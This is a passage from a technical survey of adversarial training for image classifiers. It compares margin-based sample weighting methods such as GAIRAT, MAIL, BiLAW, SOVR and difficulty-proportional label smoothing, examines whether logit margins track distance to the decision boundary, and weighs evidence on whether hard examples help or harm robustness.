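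The last test compares shapes for the weighting rule. Wang and colleagues tried a hinge and a step as well as the sigmoid, again with MAIL-TRADES. The hinge, max(0, γ(PM − b)), did badly, with 43.40% accuracy under AutoAttack. As printed, it rises with the margin, so it gives the safest images the most weight and the vulnerable ones none. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the zero weights on images with margins below b. The result is evidence against ignoring vulnerable images altogether, but it provides little evidence about which shape is best.

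The step rule gives a weight of 0.2 to images with margins above b and 0.8 to all others. It scored 50.30%, against 50.60% for the sigmoid, each with a spread of about 0.2. Two weights did about as well as a continuous range, although one of the two original complaints about κ was that it takes too few values. If b was 0, as in the rest of MAIL-TRADES, the rule doesn't need a margin, because PM-adv is above zero exactly when the classifier still labels the final attacked image correctly. The weight then depends only on whether the attack succeeded. A step count would give the same weights, 0.2 for κ = 10 and 0.8 for anything lower, except for images that cross the decision boundary at the last step or are classified correctly again after an error. Wang and colleagues don't report a control that uses step counts this way.

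## Whether output margins track distance to the boundary

PM-nat is repeatable because it needs no attack, but it may not track the input margin, which is the distance to the boundary. Output margins describe the classifier's scores at one point, while the input margin depends on how those scores change around that point.

### Dividing the margin by the slope

In a two-class linear classifier, an image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by ‖w‖₁. Every image shares that divisor, so the logit margin puts images in exactly the right order. With more classes, each pair of classes has its own divisor:

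d(x) = min over k ≠ y of [z(y) − z(k)] / ‖w(y) − w(k)‖₁

Suppose that on a cat picture the logit for cat leads dog by 1.0 and ship by 1.5, and that changing every pixel by 1/255 can close the gap to dog by 0.1 and the gap to ship by 0.5. The logit margin is 1.0, the gap to dog, but the boundary with ship is closer, at 3/255 compared with 10/255 for dog. Even in a linear classifier, the logit margin is guaranteed to rank images by their distance to the boundary only if a pixel change of a given size can close every gap by the same amount.

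For deep networks, *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the weights with gradients at the image. This gives the formula that FAB applies at each step, the logit gap divided by its slope. The result is a first-order estimate because it assumes the slope stays constant up to the boundary.

In the one-pixel example, the logit margin at the original image is 2.35 and the slope is 0.3, so the estimated distance is about 7.8. The true distance is 3. The estimate also places the boundary to the right, where the margin never reaches zero. The other one-pixel image has a margin of 6 that falls by 1 per unit, so its estimate of 6 is exact. The first-order estimates therefore rank the two images in the wrong order. The raw margins, 2.35 and 6, happen to rank them correctly. If the second image's margin fell by only 0.3 per unit, with the boundary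 still 6 away, it would start at 1.8, and the raw margins would also rank the images incorrectly.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested first-order estimates of distance to the boundary on a 12-layer network that classifies pictures as ships or planes, using 200 wavelet coefficients per picture. They searched for each image's nearest boundary point with several optimisers, which almost always agreed. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within a straight-line distance of 0.01 from the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. Two images at distances of 0.005 and 0.05 could therefore both get an estimate of 0.0025.

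Most of the error came from assuming a constant slope. A search along the estimate's direction until the network changed its decision gave distances averaging 1.06 times the true ones, although for 7% of images the search left the range of valid images first. An adversarially trained network should be closer to linear within 8/255, so the estimates for it may be more accurate.

The logit margin guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary only if its slope is also limited. If the margin can't change by more than L per unit of distance anywhere nearby, the boundary is at least margin/L away. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) builds its main theorem on this ratio. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a version for a single direction, which subtracts the linearisation error from the margin before dividing. On a small MNIST network, its linear approximation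 held about three times as far in the flattest directions as in the most sensitive ones, which an attacker would use.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* proves that the margin at an image, however large, does not by itself limit how fast the logits change nearby. The proof uses a classifier with logits A − nt and 0, where t is the distance moved from the image in one direction. The margin at the image is A for any value of n. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the boundary is only 0.01 away.

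However, this classifier is linear with two classes, so its logit margins rank all images perfectly by distance to the boundary. The theorem shows that computing a distance from a margin requires knowing the slope, but not that margins misorder one network's images. That order is what matters for weighting.

### What rescaling the logits changes

Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger but doesn't move the decision boundary. Inputs ranked by margin stay in the same order. The first-order estimate of distance to the boundary doesn't change, because the factor of ten appears in both the margin and its gradient and cancels. *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space* notes this for a general score function.

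Probability margins can change order. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the probability margin as an attack loss and write it out in logits. With the sign reversed to match PM, and m for the highest-scoring wrong class, it is

PM = [exp(z(y)) − exp(z(m))] / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

The sum runs over every class. With two classes, PM rises and falls with the logit margin, but with ten, the other eight affect it as well. Here are two images that the classifier gets right:

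| | Logits: true class, runner-up, each of the other eight | Logit margin | PM | PM with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.9995 |
| Image B | 3, 2.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.987 |

By PM, B is safer at the original scale and A is safer after the multiplication. Neither image's distance to the boundary has changed, so at least one of the rankings is wrong. This problem can affect MAIL because it applies a fixed slope and bias to PM, while the network can change the scale of its logits during training.

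Researchers who use margins to predict how well a network will generalise face a similar problem with hidden layers. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that rescaling can make a hidden layer's margin arbitrarily large without changing any classification.

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) divides each margin by a measure of the spread in that layer's activations. This correction matters when comparing networks, but it does not change the order of the logit margins within one network, because all of them are divided by the same number.

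### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues tested directly whether logit margins rank images by distance. They call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

where d is the input margin and m the logit margin, both measured from the predicted class and not the true one.

Their theorem links this property to the practical task of picking out images that are not robust at some ε. A model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the robust images from the non-robust ones without error. Margin consistency guarantees such a cut-off because the logit margin of the non-robust image farthest from the boundary can serve as one. If images have the same order by logit margin as by distance to the boundary, every other non-robust image falls at or below this cut-off and every robust image falls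 above it.

For the converse, suppose that x₁ lies farther from the boundary than x₂ but has a logit margin no larger. Set ε to the distance of x₂. Now only x₂ is non-robust, but any cut-off that catches x₂ also catches x₁. (Exact ties need a small repair. Two images at the same distance with different logit margins violate the definition without spoiling any cut-off.)

No real network is perfectly consistent, so the team measured Kendall's τ between the two margins. They ran FAB, with no limit on the size of the change, on all 10,000 test images for 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 models, mostly from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 models, and on CIFAR-100 it was between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13. For five ImageNet models, tested on 1,000 images, τ was between 0.63 and 0.78.

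The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. AUROC is the chance that a random robust image has a larger logit margin than a random non-robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the cut-off is high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust ones.

| Training method | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23% |
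| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.74 | 0.946 | 31% |
| MART, ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 0.930 | 30% |
| DyART, WRN-28-10 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| MMA, WRN-28-4 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |

Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the logit margin orders seven of every eight pairs of images correctly. In the earlier batch of 100 images, ties alone limited a step count's τ to at most 0.46. But τ gives easy pairs, such as images at 1/255 and 20/255, the same weight as close pairs, such as images at 4/255 and 6/255, so it may overstate how well a measure separates the close ones.

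The reference distances are also estimates. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the points FAB found met the mathematical conditions for a nearest boundary point. Under straight-line distance, they did for over 90% of correctly classified images, but those conditions guarantee only that no boundary point in the immediate neighbourhood is closer.

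### Why the order usually survives

To first order, the logit margin is the distance to the boundary multiplied by the slope. The margin will therefore rank images well by distance if the slope varies much less between images than the distance does. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a limit on the slope isn't enough to ensure this. If the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, an image at distance 2 can still have a larger margin (1.5) than an image at distance 4 (1).

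Their own explanation is that the layers before the last one may act locally as an isometry, preserving distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. As evidence, they compared the features of each image, the numbers that the last layer turns into logits, with those of its nearest adversarial example. The distance between the two sets of features correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis but don't establish an isometry. The explanation also requires the constant to be nearly the same for every image.

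*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result for mild perturbations, which are much weaker than attacks. In its convolutional networks, how much a perturbation shifted an image's logits was almost unrelated to the image's margin (Spearman correlation −0.02), so the images whose labels flipped were mostly those with small margins.

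### The two exceptions

Both poorly ranked CIFAR-10 networks came from methods that train on input margins. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) try to increase each correctly classified image's distance to the boundary, up to a cap. They run PGD, search along the direction it found for the point where the label changes, and reduce the loss at that point instead of at a fixed distance ε.

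DyART, from Xu and colleagues, uses a faster variant of FAB to find points on a smoothed boundary that lies slightly closer to the image than the real one. It gives each image a penalty that shrinks as the distance grows and is zero beyond 16/255, then adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered images. They object to earlier weighting methods, including MAIL, because a larger logit margin need not mean a larger input margin, which turned out to be true of their own network.

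A network with weak margin consistency can still be robust. The DyART network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, which was trained with extra generated images, had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in their survey. In Xu and colleagues' comparison without extra images, DyART's accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for standard training, 50.14% for MAIL-TRADES, 44.02% for MMA and 38.16% for GAIRAT.

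Nobody has established why the ranking fails on these two networks. The last layer is not the main cause. Logit margins equal distances in feature space, up to a constant, only if the class weight vectors are equally far apart, but correcting for unequal spacing raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART. One possibility is that training that controls distance directly lets the slope vary between images. But an MMA network trained for straight-line distance reached a τ of 0.66, so training on input margins doesn't always disrupt the ranking.

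The features of both networks still contain much of the information about boundary distance that the output margins lack. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict the FAB distance from an image's features, using 5,000 training images, a fifth of them held out for validation. This learned pseudo-margin raised τ to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART, and cut the false alarms to 51% and 33%. A weighting method would need a lot of computation to use this approach, because the features change throughout training and it would have to keep collecting new FAB distances.

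### Attackers, and networks still in training

Ngnawé and colleagues left adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector, to later work. They found that FAB's adversarial examples have tiny logit margins. On the network with standard adversarial training, 99% were below 0.06, while the cut-off for flagging an image was 11.04. But FAB stops just past the boundary, and an attacker trying to avoid detection would push further into the wrong class. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) argues that a limited budget restricts how far any attacker can push, because the slope limit L also caps the margin an adversarial example can reach. This cap is useful only if L is small.

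The application to weighting is even less certain. The correlations come from trained networks and unaltered test images, while MAIL computes its margins on attacked training images while the network is still training. The correlations are also for logit margins, not probability margins, and the study didn't test step counts. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that long training may weaken the relationship, because the features of each class tend to collapse towards a single point once a network fits its training data completely.

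Distances to the boundary also change during training, and not always in the intended direction. Xu and colleagues applied one update of standard adversarial training to each of two partly trained ResNet-18s. The boundary moved closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images in the batch that lay within 8/255 of it, even though the update was computed from those images.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* comes closest to a test during training. It compares ways of choosing which 20% or 30% of each batch to attack. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD when the method attacks 30% of each batch.

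| Data | Random choice | Smallest logit margins | Least stable under augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.66 | 92.32 | 93.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.00 | 31.46 | 37.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.73 | 13.37 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7.83 | 6.05 | 13.70 |

Choosing images by margin clearly beat choosing them at random only on CIFAR-100, and it did worse than random on Tiny-ImageNet. The margins may have ranked images badly, or the most vulnerable images may not have been the best ones to attack. The networks were also weak, since attacking every CIFAR-10 image gave only 36.09%.

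No network in Ngnawé and colleagues' list is labelled as GAIRAT or MAIL, and their results for other methods are weak evidence about those two. Apart from the two exceptions, the lowest τ of the 19 CIFAR-10 models belonged to MART, which also gives hard images more weight, but this is only one network. Kanai and colleagues found that MAIL shrinks both the logit margins on attacked images and the loss gradients. Distance depends on the ratio of margin to slope, so an image with a small margin on such a network could be near the boundary or far from it. Estimating the distances with FAB on a MAIL-trained network would show which is the case.

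## Whether vulnerable inputs should get more weight

GAIRAT and MAIL both assume that images close to the decision boundary should get more weight in training. GAIRAT argues that if a network lacks the capacity to fit every attacked image, it should at least fit the ones that shape the boundary. A better measure of distance helps only if images near the boundary should in fact get more weight, because otherwise it puts the extra weight more reliably on the wrong images.

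### What extra weight does to the margins

Kanai and colleagues plotted the logit margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. After standard adversarial training, the images fell into two groups, one with large margins and one with margins near zero. After GAIRAT or MAIL, they formed a single group with margins clustered near zero.

They explain why the weights don't help the hard images by starting with a theorem about a single image. Suppose training could move the image's logits directly, starting from zero, with a weight w on its cross-entropy loss. With C classes, the logit margin after a long time t is roughly log(Cwt). Because w is inside the logarithm, multiplying it by 100 adds only about 4.6 to the margin.

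They propose the one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR) instead, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no decision:

L = log(1 + exp(−z(y))) + Σ log(1 + exp(z(k))), summing over the wrong classes k

The first term pushes the true logit up, and the other terms push the wrong logits down. Each logit moves by about log(wt), so the margin is about 2 log(wt), and its ratio to the cross-entropy margin approaches 2 whatever the weights. With ten classes and t = 100, the formulas give a margin of 6.8 for unweighted cross-entropy, 8.3 for cross-entropy with a weight of 4, and 9.1 for unweighted OVR. Cross-entropy would need a weight of about 9.4 to match the unweighted OVR margin. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the margins under OVR were 1.87 times those under cross-entropy at the last epoch.

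The theorem leaves out the main effect of weights in a real network. Images share the network's parameters, so when two images push a parameter in opposite directions, their weights determine which way it moves. This is probably how GAIRAT and MAIL shrink the margins of easy images.

Doubling an image's margin also doesn't prove that it is more robust if the slopes of the logits double too. Kanai and colleagues therefore counted the images whose margins were too small, given these slopes, to guarantee safety within ε. They estimated the slopes from gradients at each image, so an image that passes this test may still be unsafe. More images failed the test under most importance-weighting methods than under standard training, while fewer failed under the team's own method.

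That method, switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR), changes the loss on vulnerable images and leaves the others alone:

1. Attack each batch with ordinary PGD.
2. Rank the attacked images by logit margin, lowest first.
3. Use OVR, multiplied by a constant λ, on the lowest M% and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest.

For a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, M is 40 and λ is 0.4. The other 60% of images keep a weight of 1, so no group drops out of training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs. EWAT is an earlier method that weights cross-entropy by the entropy of the network's prediction, which gives uncertain images more weight. TSOVR uses SOVR for the part of TRADES's loss that applies to unaltered images.

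| Data and network | Standard AT | EWAT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 variant | 45.6 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 variant | 23.7 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 |

SOVR beats standard training by 0.6 to 2.9 points in every experiment, while GAIRAT and MAIL do worse than standard training by about 4 to 10 points. EWAT is level with standard training in three of the experiments and two points ahead on SVHN, so giving uncertain images extra weight isn't harmful in itself.

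It is less clear how much of SOVR's gain comes from picking out the vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at M = 40. A larger M raised the margins further but widened the gap between training and test accuracy. However, the team used M = 80 for TSOVR on the ResNet-18 variant, and M = 100 when they combined TSOVR with adversarial weight perturbation, a regularisation method. That combination reached 56.4%, compared with 55.6% for TRADES with the same regularisation. At M = 100 every image gets the same loss and the ranking plays no part, so OVR must be useful even without selection.

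### Letting held-out images set the weights

Holtz and colleagues object that GAIRAT and MAIL fix the weighting rule by hand. Their method, BiLAW, learns the rule from validation images instead. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units produces each training image's weight from its multi-class margin, a list with one entry for each class j:

Δ(j) = p(y) − p(j)

MAIL uses only the smallest of these differences, which is the one for the runner-up class. Holtz and colleagues keep all of them because they found that attacks often push an image into a class other than the runner-up, and that this happens more often on robust networks.

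Training is a bilevel optimisation, meaning that one optimisation problem is nested inside another. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights.
2. Attack a batch of validation images and compute the trial classifier's unweighted loss on them.
3. Adjust the weighting network in the direction that would have made this loss lower.
4. Go back to the classifier's old parameters, recompute the weights, and take the real step.

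Let g(i) be the gradient of the loss on attacked training image i with respect to the classifier's parameters, and g(val) the average gradient on the attacked validation images. Step 3 changes the weight of image i in proportion to the dot product g(val) · g(i). An image gains weight if training on it also improves the classifier on the attacked validation images, and loses weight if training on it makes the classifier worse on them. This rule does not assume that vulnerable images are the useful ones.

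The weighting network nevertheless learned to give them more weight. Birds, cats and other animals, which the classifier often gets wrong under attack, had more images with large weights than ships and cars did. The heavily weighted pictures that Holtz and colleagues show include odd poses, cluttered backgrounds and objects that people would struggle to name. This is the best support for the shared premise, because the method could have learned the opposite. But the support is still weak, since it consists of weight distributions by class and a few sample pictures, without a measured correlation between weight and any estimate of distance.

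The validation loss can also be unreliable, because Holtz and colleagues compute it on attacked images. If the attack follows misleading gradients, a set of image weights can lower the loss by masking gradients instead of making the network robust. Their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031 give some reason to worry about this. "Direct weights" is a variant without the weighting network, in which each image's weight is proportional to g(val) · g(i).

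| Method | Small network: PGD | Small network: AutoAttack | WRN-32-10: no attack | WRN-32-10: PGD | WRN-32-10: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 45.6 | 42.9 | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Direct weights | 52.2 | 40.6 | 86.6 | 52.8 | 42.9 |
| BiLAW | 55.4 | 45.3 | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 54.8 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| BiLAW-TRADES | 56.2 | 52.6 | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

On the small network, BiLAW's accuracy is 10.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 2.7-point drop for standard training. Direct weights drop 11.6 points and end up below standard training on both networks, which suggests that the raw gradient product is too noisy, or too easy to exploit, to serve as a weight.

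BiLAW still beats standard training under AutoAttack, by 2.4 points on the small network and 3.4 on the large one. BiLAW-TRADES leads TRADES by only 0.9 and 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images. It has a clearer advantage on unaltered images, where it is four points more accurate on the large network. It achieved this with 2,000 fewer training images, because the method sets aside 1,000 to learn the weights and another 1,000 to decide when to stop training.

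### Whether hard images cause robust overfitting

The GAIRAT team attribute robust overfitting to easy images, which crowd out the attackable ones late in training. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to the hard images and conclude that GAIRAT is wrong to give those more weight.

They measure difficulty by the loss on an image's attacked version, averaged over all epochs of training. Call this average A(x). The difficulty of x is its rank among the training images, with x′ standing for a randomly chosen one:

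d(x) = P[ A(x) > A(x′) ] + ½ P[ A(x) = A(x′) ]

In the journal version (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the hardest images score close to 1. The 2021 version reverses the scale. The ranking is very stable: switching from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-34 changed an image's score by less than 0.04 on average, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about a third. An average over 100 or 200 epochs of attacks can't depend much on the path of any one attack, so the path-dependence objection has little force against this measure.

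In their first test, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on just 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. Robust accuracy on the test set declined late in training with random images, but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, the network was barely better than guessing on attacked test images, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser helped.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, report a similar experiment on a WRN-28-10, without balancing the classes. Ordinary training worked about equally well on either set, with 77.60% accuracy on unaltered test images after training on the 10,000 hardest images and 78.46% after training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training gave 39.56% robust accuracy with the easiest images but only 8.68%, which is below chance, with the hardest. So a network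 can learn to classify unaltered images from the hard images alone, but it doesn't learn to withstand attacks from them.

Liu and colleagues also tracked a network as it trained on all 50,000 images. The loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Late in training, the losses on the harder groups fell fastest while robust accuracy on the test set got worse. The GAIRAT paper's explanation covers the same period and fits the timing about as well.

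Removing images distinguishes the two explanations better. If easy images are crowding out the important ones, discarding many easy images should barely lower robust accuracy, while discarding the hardest should lower it substantially. Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 of each kind. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack that adapts its starting points.

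| Training set | No attack | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data made the network more robust, which is the reverse of what GAIRAT's account predicts, at least if "hard" and "attackable" mean roughly the same images. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points, so the hard images have some value. In a related series of tests, robust accuracy declined again when more than the hardest 20% were removed, and removal helped less at smaller values of ε.

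Liu and colleagues also warn against simply deleting hard images. When they added data in order from easiest to hardest, the network kept improving, as long as they stopped training before it overfitted.

#### What the theory covers

Liu and colleagues prove a version of their claim for linear classifiers. The data come in clusters, with the two classes of cluster k centred at a distance r(k) on either side of the origin, so a small r means hard images close to the other class. A classifier trained only on cluster l has an expected robust error of

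R = Σ p(k) · Φ( r(k) · g(r(l)) − ε )

Here p(k) is the share of data in cluster k, Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a, and g increases with r(l). Training on a harder cluster therefore gives a larger error on the whole distribution, and this increase in error grows with ε.

This theorem compares classifiers that were each trained on one kind of image, so it doesn't show how to weight a training set that contains all kinds. Another theorem in the same paper is closer to that question and is fairly favorable to GAIRAT. If some linear classifier can separate the attacked training data, adversarial training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and only the closest points determine that boundary. The GAIRAT paper used this same analogy to support vector machines.

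The 2021 version treats GAIRAT's weakness under Hitaj and colleagues' logit-scaling attack as a refutation of its claims. The 2024 version reports the weakness but drops the word "refutes". The milder wording is better supported, because GAIRAT's very steep weights could have caused the failure regardless of which images received more weight. BiLAW and MAIL-TRADES also give vulnerable images more weight, and neither scored lower than the method it modifies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

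### Giving hard images less influence

If hard images do harm, giving them less weight instead of more should help. Liu and colleagues tried this by weighting each attacked image by p(y), the probability that the network gives its true class, so that an image the network gets badly wrong counts for little. In a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, AutoAttack accuracy was 46.15%, against a published 44.48% for the unweighted method. When they fine-tuned an already robust network for five epochs with 500,000 extra images, the rule raised AutoAttack accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%.

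The same rule failed in ordinary adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' code there, accuracy fell to 25.91% on unaltered images and 21.93% under A³. One possible cause is that an image with a low p(y) gets little weight, so the network doesn't learn it and p(y) stays low. But the fast method also started from an untrained network and didn't collapse, so this feedback can't fully explain the failure.

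Lee and colleagues avoid the feedback by measuring difficulty first. They train normally for 90 of 110 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image. After rescaling, this gives a difficulty s(x) between 0 and 1, which then stays fixed. Their preferred use of it is difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which keeps each image's weight but changes its label. In place of a target of 1 for the true class, the network gets

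t(x) = 1 − (1 − λ) · s(x)

and the rest is divided equally among the other classes. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 and the hardest gets 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true logit is p(y) − t(x). Once the network gives the hardest image a probability of 0.5, the push on that logit stops, whereas with an ordinary label it would continue at half its maximum strength.

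The CIFAR-10 experiments compared DPLS with three other treatments. Pruning removes the hardest 10% of images, down-weighting lowers the loss more for harder images, and uniform smoothing softens all labels equally, by about the same amount as DPLS does on average.

| Treatment | Standard AT: no attack | Standard AT: A³ | TRADES: no attack | TRADES: A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
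| Pruning | 86.44 | 52.56 | 84.07 | 54.64 |
| Down-weighting | 86.10 | 53.20 | 84.63 | 54.88 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 86.32 | 54.02 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

Down-weighting vulnerable images, the opposite of GAIRAT's rule, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points with standard training and 0.8 with TRADES. DPLS did better and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Uniform smoothing barely changed robust accuracy, so it matters which images get the softer labels. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, and the smaller differences may be noise.

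Pruning also has the opposite effect from GAIRAT on accuracy under PGD. With standard training, it lowered that accuracy slightly, from 56.44% to 56.18%, while raising accuracy under A³, so gradient masking can't explain the gain. The evidence for DPLS on SVHN is less clear. It reached 76.53% under PGD but only 42.01% under A³, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result looks like masking. Its accuracy under A³ was still almost seven points above standard training's 35.20%.

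Part of the benefit of pruning seems to concern classes more than individual images. The hardest images come mostly from a few classes. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of class by pruning 5,000 images from the TRADES training set. Accuracy under A³ was 54.08% with no pruning, 54.64% when they pruned without regard to class, and 54.22% when they pruned equal numbers from each class, so balancing the classes removed three quarters of a small gain.

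The five hard classes are birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, and BiLAW gives extra weight to many of them. The papers on both methods report improvements. DPLS improved accuracy on the hard classes too, raising it under A³ from 35.98% to 39.44%, a larger gain than on the easy classes.

### Whether "hard to learn" means "near the boundary"

The evidence for down-weighting comes from ranking images by how badly the network does on them over many epochs, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL rank them by how easily an attack succeeds at one moment. These rankings can differ greatly, as two images show. One is an unusual but correctly labelled cat that the network has classified correctly at every epoch, though an attacker can change the answer with one PGD step. The other is a truck mislabelled "cat", which the network has confidently classified as a truck throughout.

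Lee and colleagues' count gives the cat a difficulty of 0, the same as the safest images in the set, and the truck a difficulty of 1. When the attack starts from the original image, the cat's step count is 1 and the truck's is 0, so GAIRAT gives them almost identical weights. It may be right to give the cat more weight and wrong to give the truck more, in which case both camps would be partly right.

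Liu and colleagues' measure would rank the cat somewhat higher because it uses losses on attacked images. But an image that an attack pushes just across the boundary has a loss of around 0.7 or 0.8, while a confident error can have a loss of 5, so the truck would still rank as far harder. They note that some of their hardest images are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their study does not compare their measure with margin-based ones.

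One result from Lee and colleagues suggests that the hardest images resemble the truck more than the cat. When they gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest training images, accuracy under A³ at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing those images instead raised it to 48.81%. The correct labels on these images had evidently contributed almost nothing to robustness.

Another test by Lee and colleagues does not prove their claim that a network can only memorise the hardest images. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest images got none of them right under attack, while a network trained with them got up to 100% right. But any image within ε of the boundary, such as the cat, fails under a strong enough attack, even if the network classifies the unaltered version correctly.

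The two groups are also about the same size. Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gives only about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, roughly 10,000, a weight of 0.2 or more. Lee and colleagues got their improvement by removing 10,000 images. If these are largely the same images, GAIRAT concentrates nearly all of its training on images that make the network worse.

The inputs GAIRAT weights most heavily can't be exactly the same as the hardest images, or GAIRAT would probably do much worse than it does. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gives chance-level robust accuracy, whereas GAIRAT networks keep between 30% and 45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Training on all the images during the burn-in may account for some of that difference.

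SOVR applies its stronger loss to the 40% of images with the lowest margins, which must include most of the confident errors, and it still improves on standard training. This is evidence against the view that the hardest images are simply harmful. Training harder on vulnerable images can also work together with softer labels for hard ones. MART gives hard images more weight, and adding DPLS to it raised accuracy under A³ from 52.19% to 53.18%.

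An experiment could split the training images with a low κ by whether the network has usually classified the unaltered version correctly, then modestly raise the weight of each group separately. If this helps only with the images usually classified correctly, GAIRAT's premise holds for images near the boundary but not for those deep inside another class. None of these papers reports such a test.
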